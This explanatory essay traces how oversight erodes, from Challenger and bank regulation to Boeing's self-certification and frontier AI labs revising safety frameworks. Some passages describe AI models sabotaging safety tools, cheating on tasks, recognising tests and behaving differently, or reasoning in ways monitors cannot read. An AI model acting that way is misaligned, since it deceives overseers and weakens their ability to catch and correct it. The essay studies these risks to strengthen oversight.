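A team can relax its standards together, which is harder to notice than one person doing so because everyone behaves the same way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed on an unusually cold morning. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, which the design was supposed to prevent. Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the procedures, but because each earlier flight returned safely, they came to accept some damage as normal, and then more.

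The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the pressures behind this kind of drift in 1997. Managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones, and both push the work towards the limit of what is safe. Nobody knows exactly where that limit is until they cross it. Backup safeguards can make the limit even harder to see, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold.

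*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI developer could drift. The paper reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers looked for ways a model could cause such harm without those abilities.

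In one scenario, teams first give an AI low-risk jobs such as documentation and simple software tests. It does them well, so the teams give it more freedom and review its work less closely. It then takes over the work of senior engineers, with less and less supervision. Eventually it writes most of the new software or runs large parts of AI research, and the staff no longer understand the systems well enough to notice when something is wrong.

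This can happen even if the AI has no bad aims. Barrett and colleagues consider the scenario highly plausible unless the developer has strong oversight. They rate the plausibility of a model deliberately weakening safety tools as only low to moderate, though rising. All six are outsiders who had little contact with DeepMind, and they were judging what could happen there rather than reporting what they had seen.

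A decline in checking matters most when the AI helps build the tools that test other AI systems, because its successor could then face weaker tests. People may also extend their trust to the successor, even though only its predecessor has a good record.

### Planted errors and fresh reviewers

Employers can spend less to keep reviewers attentive by planting errors. In the earlier example, the employer could secretly insert an error into 2 percent of outputs and pay the reviewer $50 for each one caught. Careful review would then earn $1 per output on average, enough to cover the effort, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. The employer would pay about $1 per output instead of $100. Yin and colleagues prove that this kind of scheme keeps effort above a minimum on every task. Reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and the employer has to remove any planted errors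 they miss.

Planted cases also make people better at noticing rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters and shapes for two rare targets. In an experiment with 32 students, adding 50 planted cases to 150 real ones raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at items that resembled the targets planted most often, but didn't examine more of the screen.

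In another of the experiments, the planted cases contained only one of the two targets, and students got no better at finding the other. Testing reviewers only with crude errors, such as commands that delete files, may therefore not help them spot a subtle flaw in a safety test. Airport security services already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. AI companies could also use planted errors to measure how well reviewers perform, as the study with the dangerous command did.

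Other remedies have a weaker record. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to solve the problem, including filming people and making them wait before they answer. A second reviewer helped in one study but not in another. Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. In the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and their success with hidden faults rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

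The evidence for rotating reviewers is only indirect. If fatigue explains the whole decline among Anthropic's testers, replacing tired reviewers with fresh ones could raise the share of dangerous commands they refuse from 5 to 17 percent, though they would still approve about five out of six. Rotation may do more against drift, since a newcomer has not yet learned to regard a damaged seal as normal.

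Companies can also ask people to check fewer cases, chosen for where human review helps most. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy let the AI decide those cases alone and gave people the uncertain ones. But reviewers who see only uncertain cases will never catch an AI that is confidently wrong, so a company using this policy for safety would still need people to check a sample of the confident cases.

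A new model is a good reason to start checking closely again. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case specify events that require a new assessment, such as a model update or a wider range of uses. The user who checks every round until three have been good could start over with each new version. If a new version came out every 25 rounds, the user would make about 21 checks in 100 rounds instead of 13. The extra checks could catch a version that was faulty from the start, but not one that behaved well for its first three rounds.

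## How political support for oversight declines

Even attentive inspectors and reviewers depend on politicians for their budgets and legal powers. Political support is usually strongest just after a disaster. It weakens as people forget the disaster, while companies keep paying to comply every year. Nobody can see the accidents that the rules prevent, so a successful regulator has little to show voters. Eventually the regulator may lose funding, staff or powers even though the danger is as great as before.

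Suppose a safety rule costs ten companies $20 million a year each and removes a 1 percent annual chance of a disaster that would cost the public $50 billion. The rule costs $200 million a year and prevents an average loss of $500 million a year, so it is worth having. But the benefit to each of 100 million households is only $5 a year. A company could sensibly spend millions lobbying against the rule, while few households would spend an afternoon defending it. A politician who repealed it would probably escape blame, because there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without the disaster.

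### Does regulation fade or accumulate?

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the legal scholar John Coffee calls this pattern in American finance a "Regulatory Sine Curve", after the wave that rises and falls. He starts from Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-funded groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones, which gives banks an advantage over investors. A crisis temporarily reverses that advantage, because ambitious politicians gain from organising the angry public and passing a reform. Once the anger subsides, the banks regain their advantage. Regulators then apply the new law hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and legislators later cut it back.

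Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's collapse brings down others, have especially few defenders. These rules restrict lending, which can lead to job losses, so even the pension funds and unions that normally speak for investors may side with the banks.

The main example in Coffee's *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. One section required regulators to restrain bonuses that reward dangerous risks. Citigroup had lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses. In 2011, regulators proposed rules that would have let each large bank largely decide which employees below its top executives the rules covered. According to Coffee, regulators never adopted those rules or a second version from 2016, and the Trump administration shelved the project. The section therefore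 never took effect, and Congress did not have to repeal it.

Another part of Dodd-Frank put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Coffee concedes that the original figure was probably too low, so part of this change may have been warranted. But he notes that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023, also fell between them. The higher threshold doesn't fully explain that failure, since the Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to any bank above $100 billion.

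Funding and staffing for oversight seem to follow the same cycle. Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* examines ten financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century. Where reliable figures exist, as in the United States, Japan and Spain, supervisors' budgets or staffing fell during the boom and jumped after the crash. But Dagher chose from the most notorious crises, so the study leaves out any country that cut supervision and had no crisis.

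Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the larger problem is that financial rules accumulate. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), she describes a one-way ratchet in which each crisis adds rules and few are ever removed. In her account, legislators act in a panic, before they know what went wrong, and adopt proposals that already exist. Many of the resulting rules are poor, but repeal has to get past both houses of Congress and the president. She proposes giving such laws an expiry date and having a panel of outside experts review the evidence before Congress votes on renewal.

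Four years after Dodd-Frank passed, regulators had finished only 52 percent of the 398 rules it required. Coffee sees such delays as a sign of the industry's influence. Romano accepts that banks lobbied hard, but thinks the number and complexity of the rules could explain the delays equally well. They also disagree about a 2002 requirement for auditors to check companies' internal financial controls, which was expensive for small firms. Coffee says regulators and Congress quickly cut the requirement back. Romano stresses that the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to exempt the smallest firms permanently, although its own advisory committee had recommended the exemption.

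Both accounts can be right if the rulebook grows while enforcement weakens. Testing them would mean tracking the rules, the supervisors' resources and their enforcement separately through a long quiet period. Romano's account predicts that all three settle at a higher level after each crisis, and that rules survive even when most experts consider them mistakes. Coffee's predicts that protection falls back towards its earlier level, and that the rules the industry most dislikes go first, whatever their merits. By 2018 the evidence on Dodd-Frank was mixed. The bonus rules had come to nothing, but Coffee himself judged the surviving rules on risky trading and bank capital a clear improvement on those before the crisis.

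Coffee also found that Europe had not followed the American cycle. It reformed more slowly after 2008 but had undone far less a decade later. He thinks this is because one party can win control of Congress and reverse a law, while no party or election controls the European Union. A lobbyist who wins over the French president still has to persuade everyone else. If he is right, oversight lasts longer where more people have to agree to end it, although the same obstacles would protect the bad rules that worry Romano.

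### Fewer penalties for banks

Enforcement is the easiest part of this dispute to count. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* uses the public lists of formal actions against banks and bankers from 2015 to 2025. Three federal agencies share responsibility for enforcement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks.

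| Agency | Formal actions per year, after Covid compared with before | Number of banks supervised, 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | down nearly 50% | down 16% |
| FDIC | down 25% | down 31% |
| OCC | up 4% | down 36% |

All three agencies took fewer enforcement actions a year on average under their Biden-era heads than under the heads before them. If enforcement followed elections, it should have fallen under President Trump and recovered under President Biden. The figures therefore don't fit well with Coffee's explanation for the speed of American retreats, that one party can capture the government. They fit better with his broader claim that the industry outlasts the public's interest, whoever is in office.

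Banks may have been breaking fewer rules. Mergers and closures also left fewer banks to punish, which accounts for most of the decline at the FDIC, where Brookings finds the rate per bank roughly flat. The OCC's rate per bank rose, mainly because of an unexplained surge in 2024. At the Federal Reserve, however, the number of actions fell by half while the number of banks fell by 16 percent, so the rate per bank fell by roughly 40 percent.

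Better behaviour does not explain that fall well. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise similar state-chartered banks, and there is no obvious reason why one group would have become so much more law-abiding than the other. Banks can also switch between the two agencies, which gives each agency a reason not to seem stricter than the other. Silicon Valley Bank grew rapidly under the Federal Reserve's supervision during these years, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors acted too slowly and kept gathering evidence while they sought consensus.

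This is good evidence, but not proof, that the Federal Reserve made less effort. Its caseload differs from the FDIC's because of the holding companies, and one failed bank doesn't show how supervisors treated the rest. Most supervision also happens in confidential letters, so examiners may have found as many problems as before and settled more of them privately. Brookings counts that as leniency too, but it would be a decline in punishment rather than in monitoring. Examining a random sample of banks equally thoroughly every year would show whether violations had become rarer.

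The Federal Reserve has since issued new principles that appear to set a higher threshold for formal action and tell examiners to defer more to a bank's own view that it has fixed a problem. Future counts will therefore probably be even lower, regardless of how the banks behave.

### Ending oversight because it worked

Bank supervisors rarely say that they are reducing oversight because banks have behaved well. The US Supreme Court came close to giving good behaviour as a reason for reducing oversight in *Shelby County v. Holder*, a five-to-four decision in June 2013.

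The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a long record of racial discrimination in voting to get federal approval before changing any election rule, even the location of a polling station. This requirement, called preclearance, applied to places identified by a formula based on literacy tests and low voter registration or turnout in the 1960s and early 1970s.

The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, emphasised how much had changed. In Mississippi, 6.7 percent of eligible Black residents were registered to vote in 1965, compared with 76.1 percent in 2004, slightly above the white rate. The attorney general objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but only 0.16 percent in the decade before Congress renewed it in 2006. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the Act deserved much of the credit. He nevertheless held that current needs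 had to justify such a heavy burden, and struck down the formula.

Besides citing compliance, Roberts objected that the Act treated some states differently from others on the basis of decades-old facts. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, makes the same point in a memorandum on the case, which notes that Congress had not updated the formula since 1975. The Court left Congress free to write a new formula. Someone could accept Roberts's objection and still want preclearance to continue wherever recent evidence justified it.

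The Act's defenders argued that these places behaved well because they knew they needed approval. Roberts replied that this argument could justify preclearance forever, however "clean" the record became. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered in her dissent, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder*, that preclearance was one of the current conditions and that ending it was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

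Roberts found a real weakness in the deterrence argument, since no record of good behaviour could refute it. But the good record didn't support his side either, just as a legislator cannot tell from sixty clean audits whether audits are still needed. The fall in objections to 0.16 percent is particularly weak evidence, because a state that expects a refusal may never submit the change. Ginsburg also had an argument that did not depend on deterrence. Congress had compiled evidence of continuing discrimination in subtler forms, such as electoral arrangements that weakened minority votes without stopping anyone from voting.

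The effects on voting rules appeared quickly. Texas announced within 24 hours that its photo ID law would take effect. The Brennan Center, a think tank that campaigns for wider access to voting, reported that places that had needed preclearance also began removing people from the voter rolls much faster. It found this even where state law on removals had not changed, so anyone tracking only new statutes would have missed those removals.

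The effect on turnout is harder to measure. In the University at Buffalo's *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (2025), Kevin Morris and Michael Miller describe a study that used nearly a billion voter records to estimate turnout in every county from 2008 to 2022. They compared counties that had needed preclearance with similar counties that had not. The gap between white and nonwhite turnout widened in both groups after 2012, but on average it grew twice as fast where preclearance had ended. According to the NLIHC, a housing charity, the Brennan Center estimates that the white–nonwhite gap grew about four percentage points more than it would have with preclearance, and the white–Black gap about five.

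Other researchers have found much smaller effects or none. Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found little evidence that minority turnout fell in the first elections after the ruling. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons compared states with and without strict ID laws from 2008 to 2018 and found no drop in turnout for any racial group. Voter turnout campaigns may have offset some of the new restrictions, and the damage may have taken several elections to build up. WUFT (2024), reporting on the Brennan Center's study, noted that the effect of any voting law is difficult to isolate. The evidence that officials changed their behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many fewer people voted as a result.

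Morris and Miller found that the turnout gap grew most in counties where the Justice Department had once blocked a proposed change, and in mostly Republican ones. It grew less in some large urban counties, such as Harris County in Texas, where local officials worked to keep voting easy. An AI regulator that has to scale back might therefore keep its checks longest at developers it has previously had to stop from doing something, even if their recent record is as clean as everyone else's.

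### AI rules cut back before they applied

Some AI rules lost political support before any company had to obey them. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but five weeks earlier the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into other products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

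According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and denied that the EU was backing down. Large technology firms had also lobbied for easier rules, and Washington had raised concerns. Unfinished standards and outside pressure are both plausible reasons for the delay, and they could both have contributed.

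Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that the basic structure of the law is intact. The same amendments ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and give the EU's AI Office more of the enforcement work for some general-purpose systems. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are cosmetic and only buy Brussels time. Her complaint suggests that the deeper argument about the law is still to come, and the law's opponents now have until the end of 2027 to win it.

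The delay fits poorly with Coffee's explanation of why European rules last, because it happened without any single party capturing the EU. The Commission, the member states and the Parliament all agreed to it, which an overview by Mondaq attributes partly to a shared worry about competing with less regulated American and Chinese companies. Having many decision-makers protects a rule from a change of government in one country, but protects it little when they all share the same worry.

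In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems, assess their impact and run risk-management programmes. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and immediately asked legislators to revise it. After two years of failed amendments, a postponement and a federal lawsuit, he signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who sponsored both laws, described himself as "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

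Colorado's new law, which applies from January 2027, relies on the people affected by automated decisions to spot problems. A company must tell them that it uses an automated system, explain a refusal within 30 days and in some cases offer a human review. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), companies may get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. But some changes are stricter. The state dropped an exemption for small businesses and a legal protection for companies that follow recognised risk-management standards, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

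On the day he signed the replacement, Polis signed a law that makes state agencies review their rules every five years. This is a milder version of Romano's expiry dates. The reviews could remove useless rules, but they also give organised companies a regular opportunity to attack useful ones.

The European delay and Colorado's rewrite came before companies had a record of obeying the rules, so neither shows support eroding after compliance. Opponents cited unfinished standards, the cost to small businesses and the risk of driving companies away. These pressures will remain once the rules apply, and after several quiet years opponents could also argue that the rules are unnecessary because companies are complying anyway. Coffee's example of the bonus rules shows that an industry may not need to wait that long.

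### Who controls the American testing centre

In April 2026 the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher within days of his appointment as director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had only an acting director since.

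In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out that month's executive order on frontier systems. The centre kept testing models internally, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By October, the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed the change on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

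On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

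The public can no longer check the centre's testing or how officials respond to the results. If the centre became less thorough, or if officials ignored a bad result, outsiders would have no published assessments that could reveal it. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result or that the centre now tests fewer models.

Complacency does not explain these changes, because political interest in testing models grew in the same months that the centre lost its ability to speak publicly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025, and his administration at first left AI companies largely alone. Then Anthropic's Mythos and other models proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. In May 2026 the centre announced its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and the June order followed. Officials had the May announcement taken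 down while they completed the order, but testing still resumed.

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois were also adding duties for frontier developers while Colorado was removing them from users of high-risk systems. This looks more like the rising part of Coffee's curve than the falling part, although much of the pressure for regulation came from the growing abilities of AI models, whereas in his account it comes from a disaster. Because several states are regulating AI, no single election can end American oversight of it, which is the kind of protection Coffee saw in Europe. The federal government could still weaken that oversight, and an executive order of December 2025 called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

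The testing centre also had an unexpected defender in OpenAI, which asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In Coffee's account, the organised industry gradually weakens oversight. But a developer may prefer a small office of technical experts to security officials who could delay a release, or to different rules in every state. Such support is useful, but it may last only while the centre is the least troublesome option.

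A secure budget would not by itself protect an AI inspectorate from political control. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created, does not depend on Congress for its annual funding. Romano criticises this because it leaves legislators with less power to correct the bureau. Yet independent funding gave the bureau little protection when President Trump put it under Mick Mulvaney, who had once called it a "sick, sad joke". Mulvaney dismissed its advisory committee after the members complained that he would not meet them, and by 2018 Coffee considered the bureau weak and muted. A hostile director could weaken an AI inspectorate in the same way, even if a compulsory fee on developers paid for it. If the law required the inspectorate to publish its findings, a government that wanted to suppress them would at least have to change the law or openly break it.

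## How rules and monitoring tools weaken while reported compliance stays high

When a government cuts an inspectorate's budget or rewrites its law, as Colorado did, it leaves a public record. Oversight can also weaken while the law, the number of inspections and the compliance rate stay the same. Companies may take over their own checks, the standard may become easier to meet, or a test may stop detecting what it used to detect. Nobody records a violation when this happens, and the compliance figures may even improve.

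### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, and since 1958 US law has let it delegate some of the work. For decades it picked individual engineers at the manufacturers, who were paid by their companies but answered to the FAA for their checks. By 2004 private designees did more than 90 percent of the agency's certification work, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Delegation saved public money and kept aircraft programmes on schedule. It also made technical sense, because a new system's designers usually knew the most about it.

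In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which gives the authority to act for the FAA to a company instead of to individuals. Boeing could then choose which of its employees would use that authority, and they reported to Boeing managers. In an October 2018 law, Congress pushed the FAA to make full use of delegation. Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

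The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to judge Boeing's certification plans independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials never learned of the change. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) described several occasions when Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a problem and did not pass it on. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, but the committee responded that a system that could pass such an aircraft was badly flawed.

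In December 2020 Congress partly reversed this delegation. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it inside a manufacturer. It also cannot delegate work on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The FAA had meanwhile stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Such a certificate confirms that one aircraft is safe to fly, and is separate from the approval of the design, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) explains. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing, because production quality had been comparable over eight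 months of data whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

The regulator with sixty clean audits had no such comparison. The FAA could compare the weeks when Boeing signed off aircraft with the weeks when the FAA did, on the same aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and it had a strong reason to do well. Better factory quality and the regulators' trust were crucial for raising production, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). FAA inspectors also stayed in the factories throughout. The comparison therefore supports letting Boeing give the final signature while the inspectors remain, but it provides little evidence of how Boeing would behave if they left.

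The final signature was not much of a safeguard when the FAA controlled it either. In January 2024, more than four years after the FAA had taken over the MAX certificates, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing, a fault that an inspector would struggle to see in a finished cabin. Moving inspectors from the end of the line to the assembly stages could therefore be justified, because it would reduce one check to make room for a better one, but this depends on the inspectors having enough time. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month after the blowout, then allowed an increase in October 2025, saying that its oversight would not change (Fortune, 2025). Unless the FAA adds inspectors, each aircraft will get less of their attention.

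The FAA's July 2026 decision does not let Boeing approve the MAX or 787 designs (Airways, 2026), and the MAX's design caused the two crashes. So far, the FAA has returned to Boeing the part of the job where the FAA's own evidence is strongest.

AI oversight starts from a weaker position than aviation oversight. Frontier developers have done their own safety testing from the beginning, and no government delegated it to them. The FAA could take back certification because it still employed people who knew how to inspect an aircraft. Governments have small teams that test some AI models, but none could take over a developer's whole testing programme at short notice.

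### When companies rewrite their own rules

Boeing at least had to meet a standard the FAA had set, but frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and revise them often. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and by July 2026 it had reached version 3.4. The table shows some changes that loosened it, with the reasons Anthropic gave in the policy and in its announcements.

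| Date | Earlier term | Later term | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | At least every six months | The short interval led to rushed tests |
| May 2025 | Security standard need not stop "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state | Need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by ordinary users was the larger risk |
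| February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Rivals without safeguards would take the lead |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | The company had grown and some details were highly sensitive |

The October 2024 change shows how a company's compliance can improve without any change in its conduct. Anthropic (2026) reports in its online history of the policy that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year. It responded by doubling the interval between rounds to six months. Under the new rule, the same round would have been about three months early. Anthropic's argument about rushed work is plausible, and a delay of three days hardly matters. But a dangerous ability that appears just after one round could now go untested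 for twice as long, unless a large increase in effective computing power, which separately triggers testing, brings the next round forward.

The most disputed revision came in February 2026. Anthropic's 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves the strictest safeguards into a list of recommendations for the industry and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

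Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race in which only some rivals are careful, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. A later version of these commitments adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

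Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds were ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The US government had turned against regulation. Some safeguards it expected to need at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Above all, if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its influence. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge because of what it expected to happen. One board member, quoted by Semafor, did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

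The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Mowshowitz reads the new text as a plan the company can change at any time, which leaves outsiders to rely on trust. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, are more forgiving. They note that the old pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version widened it to cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

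Williams and Freund make a strong case for candour, but their argument is less reassuring about the original pledge, which helped persuade people that Anthropic could restrain itself. They concede that many readers took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They also credit the new policy with adding requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

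The revision also raised one of the thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level, but that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the level. The remaining threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July.

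On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in a filing for the company's stock market listing but found no separate announcement. The declaration counts partly in Anthropic's favour, because the company had argued that the old policy's burdensome consequences gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, and under the new policy it did admit it. But the admission also has lighter consequences now, mainly security research, closer internal monitoring and further reports.

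Outsiders could not easily check how close Anthropic had been to the threshold before that. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration of its progress below the threshold, a factor of 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner, though most of the METR researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration and that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could explain, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

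OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its escape clause. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework and left political manipulation to its usage rules. In February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it tried to clarify another passage of the framework.

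### Laws that enforce a company's own words

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state therefore enforces whatever the developer is currently willing to promise. Suppose a framework calls for eight weeks of testing and a rival's launch leaves time for only three. The company breaks the law if it tests for three weeks under that framework, but complies if it first cuts the requirement to three weeks and publishes a reason. The state can still penalize a company that secretly departs from its framework, and publicity puts some pressure on companies that change theirs openly, as the reaction to Anthropic's revision showed.

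Such a law also makes precise promises riskier. A developer that promises eight weeks of testing can face a penalty for stopping at seven, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" testing. Anthropic keeps its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, a stricter state attorney general would have had little more to enforce, because the ambitious promises were in the voluntary policy.

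Lawmakers could let companies keep revising their frameworks, but remove much of the temptation to weaken them by delaying any change that loosens a rule. If such a change took effect only after six months, or only for models whose training had not yet begun, a company could not relax a rule for a model that was about to break it. Changes that tighten the framework could apply at once. Someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening, and a developer with a sound technical reason to loosen a rule would sometimes have to wait. Minimum requirements in the statute would be firmer, but legislators would have to keep them up to date.

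In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would require testing, audits and evaluators embedded in each company, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. This voluntary arrangement lets outsiders see more than the 2023 policy did, but the company could withdraw it, as it withdrew the pledge to pause.

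### When the tool stops measuring

A rule can stay strict on paper while the test used to check compliance loses its value. The most thorough study of this problem in AI is *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It examines five sources of information about an AI system, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and campaign groups.

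| Source of information | What it depends on today | How it could degrade |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Models act in tests much as they do in use, and harmful actions are easy to recognise | Models recognise tests and behave differently, or do work too complex to judge from actions alone |
| Written reasoning | Models work through hard problems in text that people can read | New designs reason internally, without text |
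| Internal activity | Researchers can interpret part of the computation inside a model | Models come to use concepts that people do not share |
| Memory | Systems store notes and exchange messages in text | Systems store memories in unreadable formats, or keep learning while in use |
| Honesty training | Models that have learned to admit faults in training also admit them in use | The honesty does not carry over to real use |

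Readable reasoning is the most informative of these monitoring tools at present. It has helped developers find models that cheat on tasks or suspect they are being tested. But models write out their reasoning because it helps them solve problems, not because developers designed it as a safety feature, and they may stop if another method works better. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several rival developers, had already warned of this. Its subtitle calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity".

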